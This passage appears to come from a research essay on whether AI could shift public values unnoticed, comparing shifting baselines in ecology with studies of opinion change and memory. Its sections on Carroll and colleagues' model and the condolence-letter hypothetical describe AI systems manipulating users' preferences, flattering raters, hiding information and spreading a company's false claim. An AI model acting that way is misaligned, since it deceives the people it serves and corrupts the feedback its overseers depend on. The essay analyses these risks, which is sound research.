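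Defenders of the analogy can reply that ecologists don't have an outside measure either. Suppose a town drains a marsh where mosquitoes that carry malaria breed, and farmers grow wheat on the land. A birdwatcher says the town destroyed the marsh, and a farmer says the land has never been in better condition. They can agree on the number of herons, the number of mosquitoes and the size of the harvest, and still disagree about whether draining the marsh degraded the land.

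Ecologists have argued about this mainly through the term "ecosystem health". Lackey (2001), in *Values, Policy, and Ecosystem Health*, complained that the concept depends on controversial, value-based assumptions that "masquerade as science". The philosopher Dale Jamieson had similar doubts about it as a technical term, because calling one condition healthy implies that it is better than another, and he was suspicious of it even as rhetoric. Other philosophers defend the term because a word can describe and evaluate at once. A doctor who calls a heart healthy describes how it works and also implies that this is good. But people don't agree on what a marsh is for, whereas they broadly agree on what a heart is for. Gillette et al. (2021) examine a wider worry that terms like this crowd out values, either by building in some rather than others or by hiding the discussion of values altogether.

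This reply removes part of the objection. Ecologists also have to choose a reference state, so they can't fault researchers who study public opinion for doing the same. But a difference remains, because a count of herons doesn't depend on what people think makes a good marsh. If ecologists' standards slip, as Pauly feared, they can use an old count to detect it. An old survey can also reveal a shift in values, but it can't show that the shift was a mistake.

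### Changes that most people welcome

Values have changed in some ways that almost nobody would reverse. In 1750, few people in Britain publicly opposed the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Someone who used the public opinion of 1750 as a reference state would have to record this change as damage, and would judge British values to be worse today than at any earlier time since 1750.

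A historian might answer that this baseline leaves out enslaved people, who had resisted slavery all along. This criticism is a good one, and it applies to many old records of "public" opinion, which often cover only the people someone thought worth asking. But anyone who corrects the baseline for this reason is relying on fairness and no longer on the age of the opinion.

Attitudes to same-sex marriage in the United States are more contested, and the data are much better. Gallup (2026) has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognize marriages between same-sex couples as valid, though it has changed some of the wording.

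| Poll | Should be valid |
|---|---|
| March 1996 | 27% |
| May 2004 | 42% |
| May 2009 | 40% |
| May 2015 | 60% |
| May 2023 | 71% |
| May 2026 | 65% |

Many supporters see this as moral progress followed by a setback, while many opponents see it as a moral decline that has begun to reverse. The margin of error in 2026 was four percentage points, so chance may explain some of the latest fall, but support has dropped in each of the last three annual polls. Most of the change was among Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the views of Democrats and independents were largely stable. So a widely welcomed change in values can partly reverse within a few years, and the polls measure the reversal but not whether it is a loss.

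The measurement also depends on how the pollster asks. In May 2004, 42% of respondents supported same-sex marriage in a poll that first asked about gay rights and relations. That July, 32% did in a poll without those earlier questions. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review many such findings and conclude that asking people about their preferences affects how they form them. Polling differs in this respect from weighing a cod, which does not change the fish's weight.

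### Two societies, two verdicts

Suppose the public of 2021 thinks a condolence letter should be in the sender's own words, and the public of 2035 thinks the comfort it gives matters more than who wrote it. Each public scores its own values and the other's from 0 to 10.

| Judge | Values of 2021 | Values of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Society of 2021 | 8 | 3 |
| Society of 2035 | 4 | 9 |

The society of 2021 would call the change a loss of five points, and the society of 2035 would call it a gain of five. Adding the two societies' scores doesn't settle the matter, because each set of values totals 12. If the people of 2035 had given their own values 10 instead of 9, the total would favor them. But nobody knows whether a point means the same to both societies, and a society could come out ahead just by rating its own values more highly. An outside referee wouldn't solve the problem, because she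 would judge by her own values.

The change could have happened because bereaved people told their friends that a letter written with an assistant's help meant much more to them than silence would have, and the friends reconsidered. It could also have happened because the company trained its assistant to claim falsely that homemade letters often upset mourners, and to steer users away from complaints about the product, so that by 2035 most people believed the claim. Both histories can produce the same four numbers, even though people learned something in the first and the company manipulated them in the second.

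### Bob, Diana and the eight rules

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) stated this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly chooses an action, the action changes the state of the world, and a reward function scores the result. Developers usually assume that the reward function, which represents what a person wants, stays the same.

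In the extended model, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, each action can change both the world and the person. The person's state of mind, written as θ, includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function, which can score any action, including actions taken in a different state of mind. When no single way of behaving is best according to every state of mind the person could reach, the researchers call the situation normatively ambiguous.

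Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories.

| Judge | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he would be naturally | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Most readers will side with the natural Bob. The researchers then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and has an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energized, she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her the next time she is tired. Many readers will side with the changed Diana, although her scores are the same as Bob's and the two models are mathematically identical. The researchers conclude that the right answer may depend on facts the model leaves out. If those readers are right about both cases, a rule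 based only on the scores will be wrong about at least one, because it has to treat Bob and Diana alike.

A rule for the system has to specify which state of mind does the scoring. In slightly simplified notation, one candidate tells the system to maximize

U = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ the system's action, sₜ₊₁ the state that follows, and θₜ the person's state of mind at that step. Replacing θₜ with the person's first or last state of mind gives a different rule. The researchers compared eight.

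| Rule | Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please. |
| Final | The person's at the end | It pays to change people by any means that work. |
| Initial | The person's at the start | The system can lock in early preferences. |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them badly. |
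| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave their natural development unchanged | Often the system can do nothing. |
| Myopic | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Some harmful influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable. |
| Privileged | One state of mind that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it. |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every state of mind the person could reach: none may prefer that the system had done nothing | Often the system can do nothing. |

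Bob's case shows how the first rule goes wrong. If the system does nothing for H steps, it earns 10H. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. The second total is larger for three or more steps, so over that span the system does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple models in which a person's preferences can change only once. If the changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

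Under the final rule, the system doesn't need to plan ahead, since one step is enough to produce a Bob who approves of what it did. The researchers think that a common way of training chatbots resembles this rule. Raters compare answers after reading them, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by flattering them or hiding information. Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but not all. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead will choose a misleading headline because it gets a click today, even though it loses the reader's trust later.

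The initial rule seems safer because it gives the system no direct reason to change what it will be scored on. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the system will keep him one. If he loses interest by chance, it will steer him back to conspiracy theories. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, because he will say that he likes things as they are. The initial rule can even push people away from the preferences it started with. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. The system makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him to write, even though he is miserable.

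Two of the rules resemble approaches from ecology. The initial rule uses the state at a particular date as its reference, and the natural shifts rule uses a counterfactual state, much as dynamic B0 does for fish. Derek is a problem for the natural shifts rule too. Without the system he would have gone on dreaming of poetry, and the rule uses the values he would have held in that case to score the outcome.

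The last rule in the table is the most cautious. Under it, the system leaves Bob alone, as most people would want, but the drawback is that it also never nudges Diana. Applied to a whole society in 1780, the rule would presumably have stopped an assistant from helping the abolitionists if any set of values the society might reach, including that of the slave owners, preferred that it stay out.

These are toy examples, and eight failures don't prove that every possible rule fails. The researchers say only that a straightforward solution may not exist. The difficulty remains even though they assume the system knows people's preferences perfectly, which strengthens their conclusion. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count. They expect their model could describe a society's changing values as easily as one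 person's.

Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences develop, instead of choosing one moment's preferences to satisfy. For example, the development should be coherent, and people should endorse it on reflection. Reflection alone can't settle the matter, since the people of 2035 may sincerely endorse their view of letters in both histories. But Kanwal and Tran also want preferences to be "epistemically grounded", which provides an outside measure for at least the factual beliefs behind a value. The claim that homemade letters upset mourners, for instance, is false whatever anyone values.

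*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the analysis to whole populations and warns of the opposite danger. Widely used systems that hold people to their earlier preferences could slow the development of a society's values, even as circumstances make those values obsolete. For example, an assistant faithful to the values of the British public in 1750 would have advised people on investing in slave ships.

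### Wanting only what one can get

Values can also change without anyone trying to change them. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams (1982), to explain adaptive preferences, in which people unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can get. If an official asked the fox, he would say that nobody had deprived him of anything. Elster argues in *Sour Grapes* that if people's wants adapted without limit, they would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so their wants could not guide decisions.

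This matters for AI because companies can remove alternatives as well as persuade people. Suppose a bank replaces all its staff with chatbots. Customers are angry at first, but five years later most say they never much cared about talking to a person. They may have learned that the chatbots are better, or they may have given up, and their answers to a satisfaction survey would look the same either way.

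Elster suggested ways to tell adaptation from learning. Adaptation usually reverses when the old options return, but learning does not. If the bank reopened a counter and the customers went back to it, they had probably only adapted. If they kept using the chatbot, they may have learned something, though Elster notes that addiction can be irreversible too. He also proposed that losing options should not reverse a person's ranking of any two things. The fox may stop caring about grapes, but if he preferred raspberries to strawberries before, losing the grapes gives him no reason to switch.

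His main historical case is the Industrial Revolution, which has the same structure as the table of the two societies. He imagines that people before industrialization ranked their own way of life highest. Afterwards they preferred industrial life to the old one, but they also wanted more than they had and were so frustrated that they were less happy overall. On the two rankings alone, he writes, "no more can be said". Comparing total happiness would favor the old way of life, but he rejects that answer because people's contentment had come partly from not wanting what they couldn't have. He thinks a gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction.

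So a rise or fall in satisfaction doesn't prove that values have improved or worsened. Elster mentions a study of American soldiers that found more frustration about promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were good. But his own solution is incomplete. He can list several ways a person's wants can fail to be their own, but he admits that he can't define what makes a want their own.

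### Judging how the change came about

The two histories of the condolence letters are a good case for checking possible answers to the objection, because a useful test of changes in values should distinguish between the two histories. It should also not classify abolition as a change for the worse.

The most natural test is to look at the process and ask whether people had accurate information, whether they could easily have refused, and whether the influence would have worked if they had known about it. A widow's account of which letters comforted her passes, since it persuades people who know what she is doing. The company's false claim fails, because it would stop working once people learned the company had made it up. Deliberate influence can also pass. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, and most people approve of teaching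 children to be fair and discouraging them from smoking.

To apply this test, researchers need evidence about the process that changed people's opinions, which the changes alone don't provide. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that some participants' moral judgements shifted gradually during a study. An AI system should follow the later answers if participants were working out what they thought, but discount the changes if the answers were only fluctuating. For the letters, a researcher would want the company's training instructions, which the company may not want to share.

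Real changes in values also tend to have several causes. Some Americans came to support same-sex marriage after a friend or relative came out, others after hearing a good argument, and some probably because they went along with the people around them. A bad process can produce a good result. A person in 1790 might have turned against slavery because of an invented story about a cruel captain, and slavery would still have been wrong.

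Preferring honest persuasion to lies is also a value, as a critic could point out, but both societies in the table probably share it. The people of 2021 would object to a change that depended on deceiving them, and those of 2035 would be angry to learn that a company had deceived them. Their scores don't record this agreement because each society was asked only about the values, not how they changed. Carroll and colleagues recognize a similar gap in their own model and suggest that future versions let people evaluate the change from one state of mind to another.

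### Signs that do not depend on direction

Another approach is to look for signs that would be worrying whichever way opinion moved. One candidate is a narrowing range of views. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests that an AI system might have an incentive to make people more alike, because less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy.

A simple measure is the chance that two people chosen at random would disagree. If a share p of the public approves of something and everyone else disapproves, that chance is 2p(1 − p).

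| Change in opinion | Chance of disagreement before | Chance of disagreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of AI-written condolence letters, from 20% to 65% | 32% | 46% |
| Support for same-sex marriage, 1996 to 2023, from 27% to 71% | 39% | 41% |
| Condemnation of slavery, from 50% to 99% (invented figures) | 50% | 2% |

The measure is neutral about direction, which makes it a poor way to judge changes in values. Disagreement about the letters increased by the same amount in both histories, so the measure doesn't detect the manipulation. It barely registers the change on same-sex marriage, although the majority switched sides. It flags only the change that almost everybody regards as an improvement.

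It can also miss narrowing within groups. In 2026, two randomly chosen Americans had about a 46% chance of disagreeing about same-sex marriage, but two Democrats had only about a 23% chance, because 87% of Democrats supported it.

Narrowing is still a reason to investigate. People may agree because they have all heard the arguments and found one side convincing, or because they no longer hear the other side. Elster's question, whether people could have done otherwise, is more useful. If people in 2035 can easily turn off the assistant and write their own letters, and most choose not to, their approval is less likely to be sour grapes. This is close to protecting people's capacity to revise their values, and it has the same limits.

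### Would the earlier society accept the reasons?

The last test is whether the earlier society could have accepted the reasons people give for their new view. This partly resembles an idea of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Elster discusses. Habermas thought that politics should do more than add up people's existing preferences, because public discussion can change them.

In the first history of the letters, the reason is that mourners find them comforting. The people of 2021 cared about mourners, so they would have recognized this as a reason and might have changed their minds if they had seen the evidence. In the second history, the reason is that homemade letters cause distress. The people of 2021 would have considered that relevant too, but they would have asked for evidence, and there is none. They would probably have been unimpressed if the only reason were that everyone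 now sends such letters.

Abolition passes the test for a large part of the earlier society. In 1787 the potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" It appealed to something many British Christians already claimed to believe. Many slave owners were not persuaded, but they profited from slavery and so poorly represent the rest of that society. The result for same-sex marriage is more mixed. Supporters often appealed to commitment and fairness, which most Americans valued in 1996. But people who believed that God had forbidden such marriages could value both and still have no reason to agree.

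This test favors the past, because a new value that draws on nothing the earlier society cared about will always fail it. But it is much less conservative than using the earlier opinions as the reference state, because it lets people move a long way from where they started as long as they can explain the steps.

In practice, the people who would have to answer have changed or died. In 2035 a researcher could ask those who still oppose the letters, but the reasons have already failed to convince them. She could ask the others to imagine their earlier selves, but people can be wrong about the past, and many believe that morals have declined when they have not. It would be better to ask people in 2021 what would change their minds and to record their answers. If many said that they would accept the letters once most mourners welcomed them, and by 2035 most mourners do, the new view meets a standard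 that the earlier public set. The answers would not cover reasons that nobody had thought of in 2021, which may matter most.

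## Whether people notice that earlier conditions were different

Suppose a researcher in 2035 asks people how the public felt about AI-written condolence letters in 2021. Pauly's argument implies that many would wrongly assume the view they hold now was always the usual one. Researchers can test this for both birds and opinions by asking people about the past and comparing their answers with records made at the time.

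Papworth and colleagues, who drew up the table of four errors, asked 50 people in a Yorkshire village about the local birds, past and present, and compared the answers with bird counts. The bird populations had changed, but 36% of the people thought the birds of the past were the same as today's. With such a small sample, the true figure for villagers like these could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

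Two different errors can lead people to tell an interviewer that nothing has changed. Suppose sparrows were the most common bird in 1985 and wood pigeons are now. A lifelong resident with personal amnesia would say that pigeons were always the most common, while her neighbour with change blindness would say that sparrows still are.

### Older and younger people

In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) asked 330 members of the public similar questions about ten UK bird species. Older people's beliefs about the past matched the survey data significantly better than younger people's, as Pauly would have predicted. Older people were also more likely to think that three declining species needed more help, so the difference in memory may affect what people want done.

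Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies of this general kind from 30 countries. About 80% of the results came from people such as farmers and fishers. For each of 77 measures, Soga and Gaston recorded which age group, older or younger, had the higher baseline, meaning that it described a richer past or a larger decline.

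| Subject | Older people higher | Younger people higher | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 24 | 7 | 11 |
| Depletion of natural resources, mainly fish | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Environmental degradation | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 55 | 9 | 13 |

If age made no difference, the 64 clear results should have split about evenly. They split 55 to 9, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. Even if all 13 unclear results counted against the pattern, 71% of all the results would still support it.

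The reviewers counted votes because the studies were too different to combine in a better way. A survey of 20 fishers counts as much as a survey of 2,000, and a tiny difference between young and old counts as much as a huge one. The studies averaged 2.0 out of 5 for quality, and only half adjusted for other possible explanations for the difference, such as gender. Soga and Gaston also suspect that some fisheries researchers who found no effect of age never published, which could help explain the 22 out of 23.

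The kind of question matters more than any of this. Some researchers asked people what they considered normal or healthy, and others asked how much had changed. Suppose a fisher of 60 says catches have fallen by 80% in his time, and a fisher of 25 says they have fallen by 20% in his. Both may be right. The younger fisher has generational amnesia only if he doesn't know what happened before he started, and we can't learn that from his answer. Soga and Gaston accept that questions about change are the more indirect measure.

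Few of the studies included detailed records of what had happened at the site, so the reviewers could not rule out memory illusion among the older people. The reviewers think it probably mattered little because nature was declining in almost all of these places. That is a good reason to trust the direction of the older people's answers, though people can exaggerate a real decline.

### Harbin, where nature partly recovered

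Where nature has only declined, people who assume the past was better will usually be right, even if they know nothing about it. Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin in north-eastern China, is a harder test of whether people know what earlier conditions were like. The number of fish species in the river there fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020. Water quality also declined, then improved from 2009, after restoration work.

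*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 1,018 people with official records of green space, water quality and fish species. Most people were right about the change in each. This result may slightly overstate public awareness, because the researchers excluded 308 other people who had skipped key questions and may have known less.

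The researchers also set a quiz of 14 questions about the area before and after construction. Age did not predict the scores, but the year a person first knew the area did. According to their model, someone who arrived ten years later than an otherwise similar person would get about 16% fewer answers right, and about 21% fewer on the questions about the time before construction. Researchers often treat age and experience of a place as interchangeable, probably because they are nearly the same in a fishing village where everyone stays for life.

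Some people who had known the old town well knew less than others about the new one. An 88-year-old retired engineer who had worked at a pumping plant there told the interviewer that he no longer had any reason to go. He remembered the old town but hadn't kept up with how it had changed, which resembles change blindness more than amnesia.

Other people had seen the decline but said only that things had improved, which Gao and colleagues classify as personal amnesia. That classification needs care, because the number of fish species fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64. Someone who arrived in 2000 has good reason to call 64 an improvement, though someone who remembers the 1970s would be wrong to.

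People who got their information from state television also did slightly worse on the questions about the past. One interviewee, a 28-year-old bank clerk, wrongly believed from what she had seen on television that the river had never been seriously polluted this century. Her mistake came from a false account rather than from forgetting, and none of the four errors quite covers that. The researchers acknowledge that the official records they used as their standard also have limits, but those records at least include the decline that the broadcasts left out.

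### Bird managers and the use of records

In 2021, three of the researchers who had surveyed the 330 people published a study of 44 professionals and volunteers who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England. They asked each person about six species: how many there were now, the most there had been, and how many there should be. Experience had no significant effect on any of these answers. The researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much in practice. For one species, less experienced people showed some sign of a lifted baseline when they judged its priority for conservation.

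Pauly's original complaint was about professionals, so this result counts against applying it to English bird conservation. An obvious explanation is that the managers have records and know how to use them. British ornithologists have counted breeding birds systematically since 1962, so a newcomer can learn from a graph what a young fisheries scientist would have had to hear from a retired colleague. Most of the public never see such graphs, which would explain why younger people in the larger survey were less accurate.

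This explanation is tentative because nobody has tested it directly. The two studies used different questions and different numbers of species, and people who volunteer to count birds are probably more interested in them than the average person. A better test would compare managers of well-recorded species with managers of species that nobody has counted for long, such as most insects. If records make the difference, managers' experience should matter much more for the insects.

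Newcomers and veterans may also agree because they share a mistaken baseline. If every manager thinks of the 1960s as the natural state of English birdlife, they may all be wrong about 1860. The reviewers of the Florida Keys had this problem with data that began in 1979. Good records can stop a baseline from moving forward, but managers need other evidence to establish one from before the records began.

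*Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar lack of difference in two rural communities in north-eastern Brazil, where people relied mostly on word of mouth. The researchers asked 210 adults whether each of ten medicinal trees had become more or less plentiful since their childhood or first contact with it. Answers did not differ significantly by age, whether people lived beside a badly degraded forest or a guarded one. The researchers suggest that older people had passed on their knowledge.

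That may be true, but the answers are weak evidence for it. A woman of 20 and a woman of 80 who both say that a tree has become scarcer since their childhood are describing different periods, so they don't necessarily agree about the past. Nobody counted the trees independently. The species also grow in people's orchards, where the young can learn about them even if the forest has gone. In several of the comparisons, older people knew more kinds of medicinal tree than the youngest adults did.

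### Getting used to the weather

Researchers can also infer what people consider normal from what they mention. Moore, Obradovich and Lehner (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States to study when people talked about the weather. People posted about it more when temperatures were unusual for the place and season, but less once the same temperatures had recurred for several years. Their sense of normal seemed to be based on the weather of the previous two to eight years.

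A simple calculation shows how much this could hide. Suppose the temperature rises by the same amount r every year, and people compare each year with the plain average of the years from two to eight years earlier. The middle of that period is five years back, so

T(y) − [T(y − 2) + T(y − 3) + … + T(y − 8)] / 7 = 5r

where T(y) is the temperature in year y. At the present rate of global warming, about 0.27°C per decade, 5r is roughly 0.14°C. After 40 years the world would be about 1.1°C warmer, and each year would still seem only 0.14°C warmer than normal. Moore and colleagues did a more realistic version with climate projections and found that departures from this moving baseline stayed close to zero throughout the century.

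They also measured the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures kept making people's posts more negative after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures, which suggests that the weather made them as miserable as before but they no longer found it worth mentioning.

This is a reason for caution about treating silence as acceptance, as Moynihan did with newspaper coverage of murders. The posts also don't show personal amnesia in the strict sense, because a person can remember cooler summers and see no point in mentioning another hot one.

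### The belief that people used to be kinder

For everyday morals, people's main error seems to be seeing a change that did not happen. American pollsters have asked since 1949 whether people are becoming less honest, kind or respectful. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) collected 177 such questions. On 84% of them, most people said that morals had declined, and they were about as likely to say so in the early polls as in the late ones. Answers from 59 other countries were similar.

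Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked for evidence of the decline in surveys that asked people about the present, for example whether others had treated them with respect the day before, or whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue in the past year. They found 107 such questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with answers from more than four million Americans between 1965 and 2020. If people had been growing steadily less kind, the answers should have become worse, but the year of the survey explained, on average, less than 0.3% of the variation in them.

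In another study, they asked people to rate how kind, honest, nice and good people in general were at five different times.

| Time | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before the participant's birth | 5.14 |
| Year of the participant's birth | 5.13 |
| Year the participant turned 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

On average, participants thought the decline began around the time they were born. People living in the same country but born in 1950 and 1990 would therefore date it about 40 years apart.

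Mastroianni and Gilbert think two ordinary habits of mind could produce this belief. People hear more bad news than good about strangers, so the present looks bad, and their bad memories fade faster than their good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If this is right, people should be less gloomy about those they know personally. Participants did think that the individuals in their own lives had become slightly kinder and more honest between 2005 and 2020. The researchers say this supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

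The yearly answers might have stayed level because people's standards fell along with their behaviour. Mastroianni and Gilbert consider this objection. They point out that drivers in Los Angeles might have called the traffic heavy in both 1942 and 2022, which would not show that it had stayed the same. Their reply is that most of their questions were about specific acts. The meaning of letting a stranger go ahead in a queue, for example, seems unlikely to have changed enough to hide a decline. The reply is less convincing for a question about respect, since people may come to expect less of it. But there is also some behavioural evidence against a decline. In laboratory games where two players can cooperate or betray each other, Americans' rate of cooperation rose between 1956 and 2017.

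These results are about how people treat one another and only indirectly about what they think is right. Poll participants could distinguish general decline from particular improvements. For instance, 59% said the treatment of African Americans had improved.

Mastroianni and Gilbert's results also expose a weakness in the research on nature. Older people in their studies reported a larger total decline than younger people did because they were looking back over more years. The reported decline per year was about the same at every age. Under Soga and Gaston's counting rule, this result would count as further evidence that older people have higher baselines, even though there was probably no decline. A difference between old and young is therefore not enough to establish shifting baseline syndrome, and Papworth and colleagues were right to insist on an independent record.

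### Guessing how public opinion has moved

People's beliefs about how common a specific opinion was are easier to check, because pollsters recorded those opinions at the time. In *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, Mastroianni and Dana (2022) compared people's estimates with the original polls for 51 opinions. For example, they asked Americans what share of the public had agreed in 1986, and what share in 2018, that children sometimes need "a good, hard spanking". They concluded that people don't know how much attitudes have shifted, or even which side is gaining support.

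Mastroianni explains in *You're probably wrong about how things have changed* that such mistakes might matter because people often do what they see others doing, and may respond even more strongly to what they think others are starting to do. If people wrongly believe that more and more others are drawn to fascism, some may try it, and the mistaken belief could help create the trend.

Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, reanalysed the same answers along with two other sets and reached a much more favourable conclusion. Across the opinions in each set, the average guess about change correlated at 0.71 or 0.72 with the real change. Among people who guessed that an opinion had moved, 70% got the direction right. Nearly everyone could tell to some extent which opinions had moved more than others.

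The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation measures whether people rank the changes correctly and is unaffected by a consistent error in size. Suppose three opinions moved by 4, 8 and 15 percentage points, and people guess 12, 24 and 45. The correlation is perfect, but every guess is three times the true change. Vartanova and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable if the question is whether Americans have a rough idea of recent history. But Mastroianni and Dana's is the better guide for anyone who plans to rely on people's memory in place of old polls, since 70% is not very far above the 50% that coin tosses would produce.

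Vartanova and colleagues found that people tend to underestimate the fastest changes, one of the consistent errors and one that is relevant to the comparison with nature. For example, people knew that approval of same-sex marriage had risen but not by how much.

Some of these mistakes are also probably not errors of memory. A participant aged 25 in 2022 had not been born in 1986. If she guessed that everyone favoured spanking then, she probably inferred it from films or from a general idea that people used to be stricter. The four-error table was designed for people who lose knowledge of the past, and it has no category for people who never had that knowledge and rely on a stereotype.

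### People's memory of their own opinions

Studies that asked people to recall their own earlier views are the closest match to personal amnesia. In "The perception of consistency in attitudes", George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) asked high-school students for their opinion of busing, the policy of sending pupils to schools outside their neighbourhood to reduce racial segregation. Some days later, the students discussed it in small groups. Each group included a student whom the researchers had given good arguments for the other side, and many of the others changed their minds. When the researchers asked them to recall their original answers, they remembered them as much closer to their new opinions than they had been. Students who had not joined such a discussion remembered their answers fairly accurately.

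Gregory Markus found something similar over a much longer time in "Stability and Change in Political Attitudes" (1986). He used a panel study in which interviewers questioned the same Americans in 1973 and again in 1982. Both times, they asked for people's views on several political issues, including the legal status of marijuana. In 1982 they also asked what people had thought in 1973. On the whole, people's recollections were closer to their 1982 views than to the views they had given in 1973.

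Few people remember what they told an interviewer nine years ago, so when asked to recall it, they start from what they think now and assume they haven't changed much. This is a sensible guess for most people on most issues, but it is wrong for the people researchers most want to hear from, those who did change their minds.

These results are better evidence than anything in Welzer's book for his claim that people's norms can change within a few years without their noticing, though they concern attitudes toward busing and marijuana, a very different case from Germany in the 1930s.

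### When bad examples become rare

People can also misjudge a trend without misremembering anything. David Levari, Daniel Gilbert (who also worked on the study of moral decline) and colleagues showed this in "Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment" (2018). Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and said whether each was blue. At first about half were. When the researchers gradually reduced the share of blue dots to 6% for some participants, those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect or paid them to be consistent.

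The same thing happened with more serious judgements. As threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected proposals they would have approved before. When blue dots became more common instead, people became stricter about what counted as blue, which is similar to what Moynihan thought had happened with crime.

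In a hypothetical office, staff hear 30 insults and 25 merely tactless remarks in an average month, and they complain only about the insults. Ten years later, they hear 5 insults and 25 tactless remarks a month, but they now count the tactless remarks as insults too, so they still make 30 complaints. A manager who looks only at the complaints will conclude that nothing has improved, although the number of real insults has fallen by five-sixths.

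Whether the staff are making a mistake depends on what the category is for. A radiologist who sees fewer tumours should not start calling harmless shadows tumours. But a society that has stopped flogging prisoners may reasonably start to object to solitary confinement. People who do this are raising their standards, perhaps knowingly.

Levari's results also make the evidence on moral decline harder to interpret. If people's idea of disrespect widens as disrespect becomes rare, their ratings could stay the same as easily when behavior improves as when it worsens. This is another reason to give more weight to the questions about specific acts.

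### Missed changes and imagined ones

The table shows where each result fits among the four errors.

| Result | What researchers checked it against | Nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| Papworth and colleagues: 36% had a static picture of the birds | Bird counts | Personal amnesia or change blindness |
| Jones and colleagues: younger people knew less about past birds | Bird surveys | Generational amnesia |
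| Soga and Gaston: older people usually had higher baselines | Detailed records in only some studies | Generational amnesia, perhaps with some memory illusion |
| Gao and colleagues: most people were right | Official records | Personal amnesia and change blindness in a minority |
| English bird managers: experience made no significant difference | Each other's answers | None found |
| da Silva and colleagues: age made no significant difference | Each other's answers | None found |
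| Moore and colleagues: people stopped remarking on unusual temperatures | Weather records | Closest to personal amnesia, but memory untested |
| Mastroianni and Gilbert: people saw a moral decline | Repeated surveys | Memory illusion |
| Mastroianni and Dana: people misjudged changes in opinion | Old polls | Memory illusion in those old enough to remember |
| Goethals and Reckman, and Markus: people misremembered their own views | The same people's earlier answers | Personal amnesia |
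| Levari and colleagues: people widened a category | The known mix of dots, faces and proposals | None, because the standard moved |

In the studies of nature, people who were wrong had mostly missed a change that had happened. When pollsters asked about other people's morals, respondents reported a change that had apparently not happened. Part of this contrast comes from the cases that researchers chose, so it may not mean that nature and values produce opposite errors. People can easily overlook a real decline in fish, but if everyday kindness has stayed level, their only possible mistake is to imagine a change.

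Errors about opinions that did change are a fairer comparison, and they look more like errors about nature. People underestimate the fastest shifts in public opinion, and those who have changed their own minds tend to forget it. Values seem peculiar in that the same person can both perceive a change that didn't happen and miss one that did. For example, she may wrongly believe both that the country has become less decent since she was young and that her own views have hardly changed.

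This suggests that neither public alarm nor public calm would be good evidence about how AI has shaped people's values. If most people in 2035 say that AI has made everyone less sincere, majorities were already making similar complaints about their fellow citizens in 1949. Many of those who say they always approved of AI-written condolence letters may also be wrong about their earlier views.

The second error matters more for the feedback problem, because developers mostly ask people for their own opinions and seldom for their view of the nation's morals. If the company behind the letters asked its users in 2035 whether the assistant had changed their view, many of those whose view had changed would probably answer "no" honestly.

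## Whether AI is changing what the public values

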